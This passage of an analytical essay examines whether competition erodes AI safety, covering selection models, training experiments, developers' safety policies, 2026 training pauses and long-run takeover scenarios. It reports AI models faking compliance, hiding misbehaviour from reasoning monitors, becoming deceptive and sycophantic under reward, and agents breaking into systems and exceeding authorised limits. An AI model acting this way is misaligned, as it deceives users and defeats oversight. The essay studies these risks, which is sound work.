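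Lo and Zhao illustrate the model with *p* = 0.05, *c* = 0.10, *m* = 2 and *h* = 1. They assume that people always judge correctly and that the lineage can't restore itself. With *p* = 0.05, a typical run of 20 generations contains 19 ordinary generations and one shock.

| Share of copies aligned | Growth factor in an ordinary generation | Growth factor in a shock | Size after 20 generations (fully aligned = 1) |
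|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 75% | 1.85 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The half-aligned lineage does best. It grows faster than a fully aligned one in ordinary times, and enough of its copies survive the shock to start again. In general, the most successful share is

*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*/*h*)/(2*s* − 1),

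or zero if this is negative, or one if it is greater than one. The formula applies when *s* is above one half. When people are no better than chance at telling the two behaviours apart, helping them brings no advantage.

Being somewhat better than chance isn't enough either, because people who misjudge AI systems also rescue self-directed copies, which then get their insurance for free. If the lineage can't restore itself, selection favours some alignment only when

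*s* > [(1 − *p*)*c* + *p*] / [(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*].

With shocks in 5 per cent of generations and a penalty of 10 per cent, people have to judge correctly about 74 per cent of the time. If shocks occur in only 2 per cent of generations, the threshold rises to about 86 per cent, and even perfect judgement would sustain an aligned share of only 20 per cent. Accuracy of 90 per cent would sustain about 8 per cent. Once the lineage can restore about a fifth as many copies as people can, no level of accuracy is enough.

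The insurance therefore works only while AI systems depend on people and people keep rewarding the better-behaved ones. Lo and Zhao point out that the second condition creates a free-rider problem. Judging AI systems accurately takes effort, but everybody benefits from better-behaved systems, so people who leave the judging to others may do better than those who do it.

These thresholds assume, rather pessimistically, that people help only after a disaster. Lo and Zhao also allow people to reward good behaviour in ordinary generations. If people judge correctly 90 per cent of the time and aligned behaviour lowers a copy's yield by 10 per cent, a reward worth 12.5 per cent of a self-directed copy's normal yield is enough for selection to favour full alignment. Customers who pay more for a trustworthy assistant could easily provide a reward that large. The mixture also depends on copies behaving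 independently of one another. If all copies of a model made the same choice in each generation, selection would usually favour a pure strategy.

### Penalties that are too heavy

In the prisoner's dilemma with a regulator, any expected fine above 1 was enough, and a larger one did no harm. Lo and Zhao find that a heavier penalty can be worse when inspectors make mistakes. Suppose inspectors misjudge one AI copy in ten and block a fraction *π* of the successors of any copy they consider self-directed. A copy can comply, which reduces its growth by 10 per cent, or ignore the rule. It can also give up 15 per cent of its growth to appear aligned without being so, or 20 per cent to reproduce where inspectors can't reach it.

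When *π* is 0.1, ignoring the rule is best. When it is 0.3, genuine compliance is best, with a growth factor 0.873 times the unrestricted one, compared with 0.850 for copies that fake compliance. When it is 0.9, copies that genuinely comply lose so much to mistaken penalties that their factor falls to 0.819, and faking is best. Genuine compliance is best only when *π* is between about 0.12 and 0.56. If inspectors halved their error rate, even the heaviest penalty would no longer make faking better than complying, so improving their tests might do more good than raising the penalty.

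Lo and Zhao cite an OpenAI experiment with a similar result. The researchers chose to penalise models whenever their written reasoning revealed misbehaviour, and they observed that under strong pressure the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

Ending the penalties can also undo their effect. If people then help all AI systems indiscriminately, and aligned behaviour reduces reproduction by 5 per cent in each generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8 per cent of its earlier value after 50 AI generations. Lo and Zhao equate this to roughly one human generation, assuming a new AI generation about every six months.

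Lo and Zhao also ask whether people would survive alongside AI. They assume that aligned activity makes the human population grow and that self-directed activity makes it shrink, and find that selection may favour some alignment but too little to sustain the human population. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, people got past the danger within ten human generations in 52 per cent of runs. Outcomes differed because shocks came at random times, and some held AI back long enough for the human population to grow. The 52 per cent is not a real-world forecast, because Lo and Zhao chose both the selection rule and the effects on human growth, and they say that the important quantities are difficult to estimate.

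### Moloch's Bargain

Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University used actual language models to test whether competing for an audience makes AI less honest. Their paper *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) is named after the same figure as Alexander's essay. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of people with different backgrounds, who read competing messages, commented on them and chose one.

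El and Zou used two training methods, rejection fine-tuning and what they call text feedback. In the first, a model writes several versions of a message and trains on the one the audience preferred. In the second, it also learns to predict the audience's comments, so it gets information about why a message won. They then used a language model to check the messages for deception and other misconduct.

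| Task | Gain in success | Rise in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

Misconduct increased in nine of the ten comparisons that El and Zou highlight, which cover five kinds of misconduct and two models, even though they had instructed the models to be truthful. Disinformation rose by 188.6 per cent, nearly tripling, but a percentage increase doesn't show how common it was. The figure would be the same for a rise from one post in 100 to about three as for a rise from 20 to about 58.

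The experiment shows that a model can become more deceptive when its trainers reward it only for winning, even if no one asks it to deceive. That supports the premise that dropping a constraint gives a competitor an advantage, but only for this audience and this reward. The simulated customers never received the product, so they couldn't discover that the pitch was false, return the product or warn their friends. GPT-4o mini may also be easier to fool than people, or have different preferences.

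The reward left out everything that happens after a choice. Suppose a company makes $10 on each sale and training raises its sales from 1,000 to 1,063, a gain of $630. If 16 more customers than before discover that they were misled, and each costs the company $40 in refunds and lost business, the company loses $640, more than it gained. In a market where customers rarely discover the truth, the company would keep the gain. El and Zou chose a reward that counts the gain and ignores the later cost, so their results can't show which of these markets is more common.

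It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from competition. During training, the audience compared drafts by the same model, so a monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its model the same way. Rivalry might make a company more willing to do so, but the experiment didn't test that. It also didn't let a successful seller take over a market, so selection acted on messages, not firms.

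El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o mini through the company's training service, which rejected the election material because of OpenAI's restrictions on political content. This is a small example of a rule from outside the competition affecting what succeeds, though anyone could still train the open models.

### Real people as the audience

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with one of 19 language models and measured how far their opinions moved. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by as much as 51 per cent, and changing its instructions did so by as much as 27 per cent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

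Hackenburg and colleagues chose persuasion as the goal, but they measured changes of opinion in real people. Their study is therefore stronger evidence that training for influence can reduce accuracy than a study with a simulated audience would be. It doesn't show that the false claims caused the persuasion. The most persuasive models included many factual claims in their answers, and they may have made more mistakes simply because they produced more claims quickly. If so, a model that checked its facts might persuade people just as well.

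Companies also let real users influence which models they keep. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. In small tests before the release, users had seemed to like the new version. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release, following public complaints. Users' preferences acted here as a real-world selection rule and favoured flattery, as both Hendrycks and Heylighen would expect, but OpenAI overrode those preferences by withdrawing the model.

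A similar process takes place on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. The version Meta entered publicly was tuned for conversation and ranked second. The version people could download ranked 32nd when the site tested it later. Visitors' votes affected what Meta showed them, but this is little evidence of whether visitors would reward a model for breaking rules.

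### Agents that cooperate

The pressures on AI agents may differ when they interact mainly with each other. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues list selection pressures among seven factors that could make groups of agents dangerous. They count both training by developers and later choices by users as selection.

They worry that agents trained to beat opponents may remain aggressive or deceptive when they should cooperate. Agents that learn from human writing may also pick up human biases. When agents train against each other, each improvement in one puts pressure on the others to improve, which could produce dangerous abilities that no developer asked for. The report is mainly a survey of possible risks and doesn't measure how often competition between deployed agents produces these traits.

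In some experiments, cooperative agents have won. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), had groups of twelve agents play a game in which one agent can give away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents could see how a potential recipient had treated others. After each generation, the richer half survived, and new agents received the survivors' strategies as advice before forming their own.

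Over ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous, and as a result much richer. Agents based on Gemini 1.5 Flash improved far less, and those based on GPT-4o failed to build up cooperation. All three faced the same selection rule, which Vallinder and Hughes had chosen, so the rule alone didn't determine the outcome. The outcome also depended on what the first agents were like and whether they used the information about each other's reputations. Even Claude's results varied considerably between runs. But each population used only one model, so generous Claude agents never had to survive among agents based on a less generous model.

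In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the same repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments, along with classic strategies such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Under a rule the researchers chose, strategies with higher scores had more copies in the next phase.

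Payne and Alloui-Cros also varied the chance that a match would end after each round. With the usual payoffs, cheating a cooperator earns 5, rather than the 4 in the example of the two firms, so a threat to stop cooperating for good deters cheating only if the chance of another round is at least one in two, rather than one in three. When they reduced the chance of another round to one in four, Google's Gemini mostly cheated and did well, while OpenAI's model went on cooperating and did very badly. Cooperative agents were much more successful in tournaments with longer matches, so whether a willingness to cooperate was a handicap depended largely on the length of the matches.

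## What AI developers have done with their safety commitments under competition

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models competed in these tournaments, are in a repeated game with each other. They bring out rival models every few months and can see much of what the others release. They have also published promises about the safeguards they will have in place before they build or sell dangerous systems. These promises constrain the companies, and keeping them has begun to take time and money.

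The strong reading of the selection argument predicts that developers will drop safety commitments once keeping them becomes a disadvantage, whatever laws or agreements exist, and that any developer who keeps them will fall behind. The conditional reading predicts that developers' conduct will depend on rules, incidents and agreements, so they may become stricter as well as laxer. Both readings predict that a commitment unprotected by rules or agreements will weaken, so evidence that one has weakened doesn't favour either reading. Better evidence comes from developers who accepted a disadvantage that their rivals could avoid, and from what happened to them afterwards.

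### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models that reach OpenAI's High level need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach the next level, Critical, also need them during development. But OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could increase the risk to everyone and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards".

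OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this, and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". If two developers both followed that last condition, neither could go below the other, so they couldn't push each other to lower their safeguards. A third developer without such a rule could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. This is close to what happens under intense competition in Dewatripont and Tirole's model.

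OpenAI's reasoning is sound if the rival's system makes OpenAI's safeguards pointless, for example because anyone can download a model that gives the same dangerous help. The reasoning is weaker if each release adds a little to the danger, since several developers could each decide that their own addition is too small to matter. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when OpenAI published it. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If those reports were right, they are better evidence of erosion than the clause, which only permits something OpenAI may never do.

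Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It always kept the right to revise the policy, including if other developers made no similar commitments. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause.

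Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites "a collective action problem" as a reason against pausing alone. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

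The policy also says that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic changed its promise because it expected to face careless rivals, not because it had already lost to them, so the change is evidence of a trap rather than of selection. It also shows how belief in the selection argument can help make it true, since a company that expects careful developers to lose may stop being careful before anyone has overtaken it.

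Competition wasn't the only reason. When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. It also blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate" and doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible", so competition doesn't explain why that protection is missing.

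The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has a significant lead in building a highly capable model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while the lead lasts. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. One careless competitor close behind would cancel both commitments. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of providing the evidence, all five would provide it only about a third of the time. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

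Before Anthropic loosened it, the older policy made the company develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it introduced these safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and says that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on them. Here the third premise, that competitors copy what succeeds, worked in favour of a constraint, although a company can copy the format of a safety policy without copying its most expensive promise.

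### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

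OpenAI went further in September, after another incident. It said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to the report, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

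These decisions count against the strong reading, because OpenAI gave up training time and a nearly finished product while its rivals were still releasing models. They fit the conditional reading's prediction that incidents change conduct. However, OpenAI may not have given up much profit. An agent that exceeds its authority could damage a customer's business and get its developer sued. Like a reactor owner who fixes small faults to avoid a shutdown, a developer has selfish reasons to keep such a product off the market. A product that pleased its buyers and endangered only other people would be a harder test.

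The Critical level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provided a somewhat harder test. In April 2025, when it had no model with Critical hacking abilities, OpenAI promised to halt development of any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level, and it paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model, with its full hacking abilities open only to a small group of testers. The promise slowed OpenAI down by a matter of weeks. It was up to OpenAI's own leaders to decide whether the safeguards were adequate.

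### Asking for a common limit

In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). The signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research by AI itself. The statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. It doesn't call for a pause, as The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

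The signatories evidently believe the conditional reading. They say that competition stops each of them from slowing down, and they ask for something outside the competition to change that, much as the fish farmers needed an inspector. Signing required little sacrifice, so the statement is weak evidence of what they would give up, but it is better evidence that they don't regard the pressure as irresistible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

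In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that more capable agents could turn incidents like the summer's into catastrophes. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
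2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Of the three steps in its CEO's essay on slowing AI development, Anthropic committed to taking only the first without waiting for others. That step is to place an evaluator inside the company, and Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. An evaluator doesn't slow a company down much, but could make a later agreement to slow down possible, because rivals could check that everyone was keeping it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public.

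Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. Part of the pressure on developers therefore comes from a law to which governments could make an exception. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits at the end of September, but it is voluntary.

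### What happened after October

Anthropic's restraint lasted into the winter and in some ways increased. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described further steps Anthropic had taken on its own. It had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and would wait 14 days before using any new one to improve the capabilities of its successors. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

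The six-week delay came without an incident, so it is better evidence against the strong reading than the summer's pauses. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

The 14-day wait delays Anthropic much less. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If a new model doubled the speed of research and nothing could replace it, two weeks without it would set Anthropic back about one week. The actual delay should be shorter, because older models can still help. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Over six generations of models, this would add up to 360 to 540 days of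 waiting, compared with 84 under Anthropic's own rule.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticised the shorter wait. After the September essay, he had compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon and offering to slow down to 50. He now thought he should have written 85 instead of 50. If he is right, Anthropic is keeping a constraint far too weak to prevent a disaster. That would be an objection to Amodei's policy, but wouldn't show that competition makes restraint impossible.

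A more basic doubt is whether the delay put Anthropic at any disadvantage. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date for pretraining, and nobody outside will see when it begins. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The warning shows that Anthropic took the second premise seriously, although companies list many risks in a prospectus that never materialise.

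OpenAI's summer pauses ended as planned, and it restarted its big training run on 28 August. It set confidence in its additional safeguards as the condition for ending the September pause, but left itself to judge when it had met that condition.

There are a few signs that Google gained in the meantime. According to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site hostile to Amodei's proposals, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. But Google must have trained those models before or during the autumn, so a delay that began in November contributed little to them. If Anthropic loses ground because of that delay, the loss should appear in 2027, when the postponed model would otherwise have been on sale.

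Amodei thinks restraint can also help a company compete. He says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. It would count against the second premise in the market for talented staff, who are scarce and can see how a developer behaves more easily than customers can.

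However, this is one chief executive's account of his own recruiting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want a job there. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, so it pushes its rivals to build more powerful systems as well as safer ones. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

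### Safer cars and failed rivals

The clearest claim that careful AI companies win comes from the self-driving car industry. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared four developers. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, expanded cautiously, published safety data and had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had a worse record. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and critics often accused Tesla of using its customers as test drivers. By 2025 Waymo led the market, Cruise was closing and Uber had sold its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the link between safety and market success was causal.

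They describe races to the bottom in safety as very common in the history of industry, without claiming that markets always work this way. Their examples include steamboats, mining and meatpacking. In their view, such races happen when a company can leave others to pay for its accidents, and end when regulation makes the company pay. They regard social media as a case where AI companies neglected safety and regulators were slow to respond.

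Four companies are a small sample, and they differed in more than caution. Waymo started early and had a rich parent company that could pay for years of losses. Shleifer would expect such a company to spend more on safety, so its wealth may explain both its caution and its success. Tesla also fits the pattern badly, because it has stayed in business and started a robotaxi service in 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor say regulation played a small but helpful part, though it seems to have been decisive in Cruise's case. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise never recovered, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. The state influenced which companies succeeded by taking a competitor off the road, which supports the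 conditional reading more than the idea that careful companies win unaided.

Enforcement is also easier after a car crash, because the crash happens in public, investigators usually know whose car it was, and the victim can sue. If somebody used a language model to help design a weapon, it might take years to find out which model they had used, if anyone ever did.

### What revenue can show

If constraint did serious commercial harm, Anthropic would be a likely company to have suffered it. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Yet Reuters, citing a single source, reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. On 30 November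 its shares were about 19 per cent above the price at which it first sold them. They rose that morning, when news of the training delay came out, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them the same day.

OpenAI's figures don't show an obvious penalty either. Its recurring revenue rose from more than $40 billion a year in mid-August to nearly $70 billion in late September, according to press reports based partly on unnamed sources. OpenAI was pausing some of its training for much of that period.

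These numbers rule out immediate ruin but little else. A company earns this month's revenue from models it trained months ago, so a pause in training can't reduce sales until the delayed model would have gone on sale. Sales were also growing fast enough to hide a large loss. If a delay had cost OpenAI 5 per cent of its revenue, the figure for late September would have been about $70 billion instead of nearly $74 billion, and nobody outside the company could have detected the loss.

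Market share has the same problem, because it doesn't show what share Anthropic would have had if it had released Mythos in February. It also depends on the market measured, since a company can lead in programming tools and lag in consumer chatbots. It's also unclear which developer counts as the constrained one. Anthropic dropped a pledge and later delayed a model, while OpenAI gave itself permission to loosen its safeguards and then shelved a model. With so few companies, and both changing course several times within two years, one can't separate the effect of constraint from that of product quality. A real test would need many developers, or a rule that bound only some of them for reasons unrelated to their success.

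### Rules that bind

Developers could revise all the promises described so far on their own. Binding rules such as Illinois SB 315 weaken the fourth premise, that nothing outside the competition changes what succeeds, because a developer that breaks one risks a penalty as well as damage to its reputation. Amodei argued for binding regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill.

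The effect of such a rule depends on what it requires and the consequences of ignoring it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, obliges large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. A company with revenue of $65 billion a year earns that in about eight minutes. Damage to its reputation or lawsuits might deter it more. The law also lets developers write their own frameworks and change them if they explain why. It therefore discourages developers from breaking their promises but does little to stop them withdrawing those promises, and a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less.

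Anthropic loses time to its rivals when it waits alone, but if the law made every American developer wait 60 days, none of them would gain on another by waiting less. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside each company to check that it complies. He also wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed all the safety rules. Mowshowitz agrees about liability, but doubts that it would be enough alone.

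Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, replied that Amodei had thought hard about how to align AI but not at all about how to align the officials who would control it. He also warned that incumbents would write the rules and use them to keep others out. Edith Penrose pointed out that firms try to change their environment, and a company that asks for regulation may want protection from smaller rivals. A waiting period that covered only the most capable models would hold back the leaders more than their challengers, but expensive audits could hold back the challengers more. Developers in other countries could skip both unless their own governments adopted similar rules.

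## Whether competition removes everything but fitness in the long run

The evidence from markets, states and AI developers covers a few centuries at most. According to a more general version of the selection argument, competition will, given enough time, eliminate anything that doesn't help its bearer survive and spread. That includes things people rarely think of as constraints, such as friendship, art and perhaps consciousness.

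In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues took the genetic material of a virus that infects bacteria and put it in test tubes with the enzyme that copies it. They kept moving samples to fresh tubes, so the molecules that copied fastest supplied most of each new round. The molecules no longer needed the genes for infecting bacteria, and every extra letter took time to copy, so after 74 transfers they had lost 83 per cent of their length. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) compares future AI to these shortened molecules, known as "Spiegelman's monsters", and suggests that systems which needn't respect human life and property may beat those that try to protect us.

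The molecules lost the parts that were slow to copy and useless in a test tube. Whether human values would also be lost depends on how much of a disadvantage it is to keep them and on which traits help in the environment.

### Bostrom's uninhabited society

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom imagined minds that run on computers and can hire specialised programs for any task. One program does a mind's accounts, another puts its thoughts into words, and a third manages its life according to its goals. Some minds would rather do these things themselves, but they would lose out to more efficient competitors. If the most efficient arrangement turned out to be a network of programs with no conscious mind among them, the result would be what Bostrom called "a Disneyland without children" in *Superintelligence* (2014), a rich and brilliant society with nobody to enjoy it.

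In his other scenario, consciousness survives but leisure doesn't. People may enjoy humour, dancing and art partly because these once advertised a healthy brain to potential mates and allies. Minds that could inspect each other directly would have easier ways to prove their abilities, and might do nothing but repetitive work. They might not suffer, though. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence* reposted online, Bostrom (2017) warns against judging this by imagining how we would feel in their place. A mind that competition had shaped for the work might like it.

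Bostrom offered these scenarios as possibilities and didn't claim that either was likely. Present conditions are weak evidence about them, because humans aren't in evolutionary equilibrium. Bostrom (2009) pointed out that Malthus would have been surprised to see fertility fall in rich countries. When Bostrom wrote, world population was growing by just over 1 per cent a year and the economy by about 3 per cent, which doubles income per person roughly every 35 years. But biological evolution needs many generations to change how many children people want, so a few prosperous centuries can't show that the pressure has gone.

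### Hanson's frontier

Robin Hanson argued in "This Is the Dream Time" (2009), the source of the phrase Alexander borrowed, that this temporary prosperity lets people hold beliefs and values that don't help them have more descendants. He expects later generations to live near subsistence again, as most of our ancestors did.

Population growth can't continue at recent rates. At 1 per cent a year for 10,000 years, today's population would multiply by about 10⁴³, and the people would contain far more atoms than our galaxy. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes more generally that nothing can reproduce exponentially for ever, because each entity takes up space. But a limit on numbers doesn't make anyone poor if the population stops growing before reaching it. Hanson's forecast also requires that some groups keep growing when others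 stop, and that nobody prevents them.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what such groups might do in space. Colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other stars. If a colony launches *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the trip, it leaves *G* = *N*/*A* successors. When one in 1,000 survives, a colony that waits until it can launch 3,000 seeds has three successors. If it launches as soon as it can send 1,000, it has only one, but its line moves outwards faster. Groups that launch sooner get ahead, so the frontier is eventually occupied by colonists who travel at the highest average speed at which they can still replace themselves and have no resources left over for anything else.

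Hanson explicitly assumed that colonists' values differ or can change, that colonies are free to act on those values, that the process runs for a long time, and that whoever reaches an unoccupied star first gets to keep it. He thought property rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

Hanson's model describes the frontier, but most of the colonised universe would lie far behind it. In an email discussion of the paper, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked whether the interior might be left relatively untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted it would stay that way for long, but said one would have to work out a model to know. A decade later, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era", which is the conditional reading of the selection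 argument applied to the colonisation of space.

### Losing influence without a coup

Two more recent works describe the same pressure in economies more like ours, where no AI system seizes power. In "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web", in which companies automate their management one by one. Those with fewer people involved in management make faster and better deals, increasingly with each other. If one board refuses to automate, its competitors take its contracts. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it leads to the same result whichever agents carry it out, so stopping any one company wouldn't help.

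Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens, even if elections and property law remain. A government funded by taxes on AI companies may come to treat its citizens as some oil states treat theirs. These systems also affect each other. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their money on changing the laws that protect workers.

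The obvious reply is that people could own the machines. In his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. Parents needn't be good at fighting to protect their children if they can hire a security guard. Carlsmith thinks human labour will be hopelessly uncompetitive in the long run, but that human values could still do well if capable AI systems served those values. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related objection to Critch, arguing that an economy could destroy its owners only if it contained AI systems that weren't doing what their owners wanted.

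This reply works as long as courts and police enforce the claims of shareholders who contribute nothing. Kulveit and his colleagues doubt that these institutions will keep serving people who have become useless to them. Their paper is therefore strongest as an argument about political power. They describe a plausible mechanism but don't estimate how fast it would work, or how much people could do to protect their position while they still had influence.

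### The same forecast, welcomed

Nick Land, who told people to obey Gnon, shares much of this forecast. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in "Meltdown" (1994). Carlsmith reads Land as thinking that capitalism already tends towards the pursuit of power and intelligence for their own sake. Land writes with evident excitement about a future similar to the world without people that Bostrom describes as a catastrophe to prevent.

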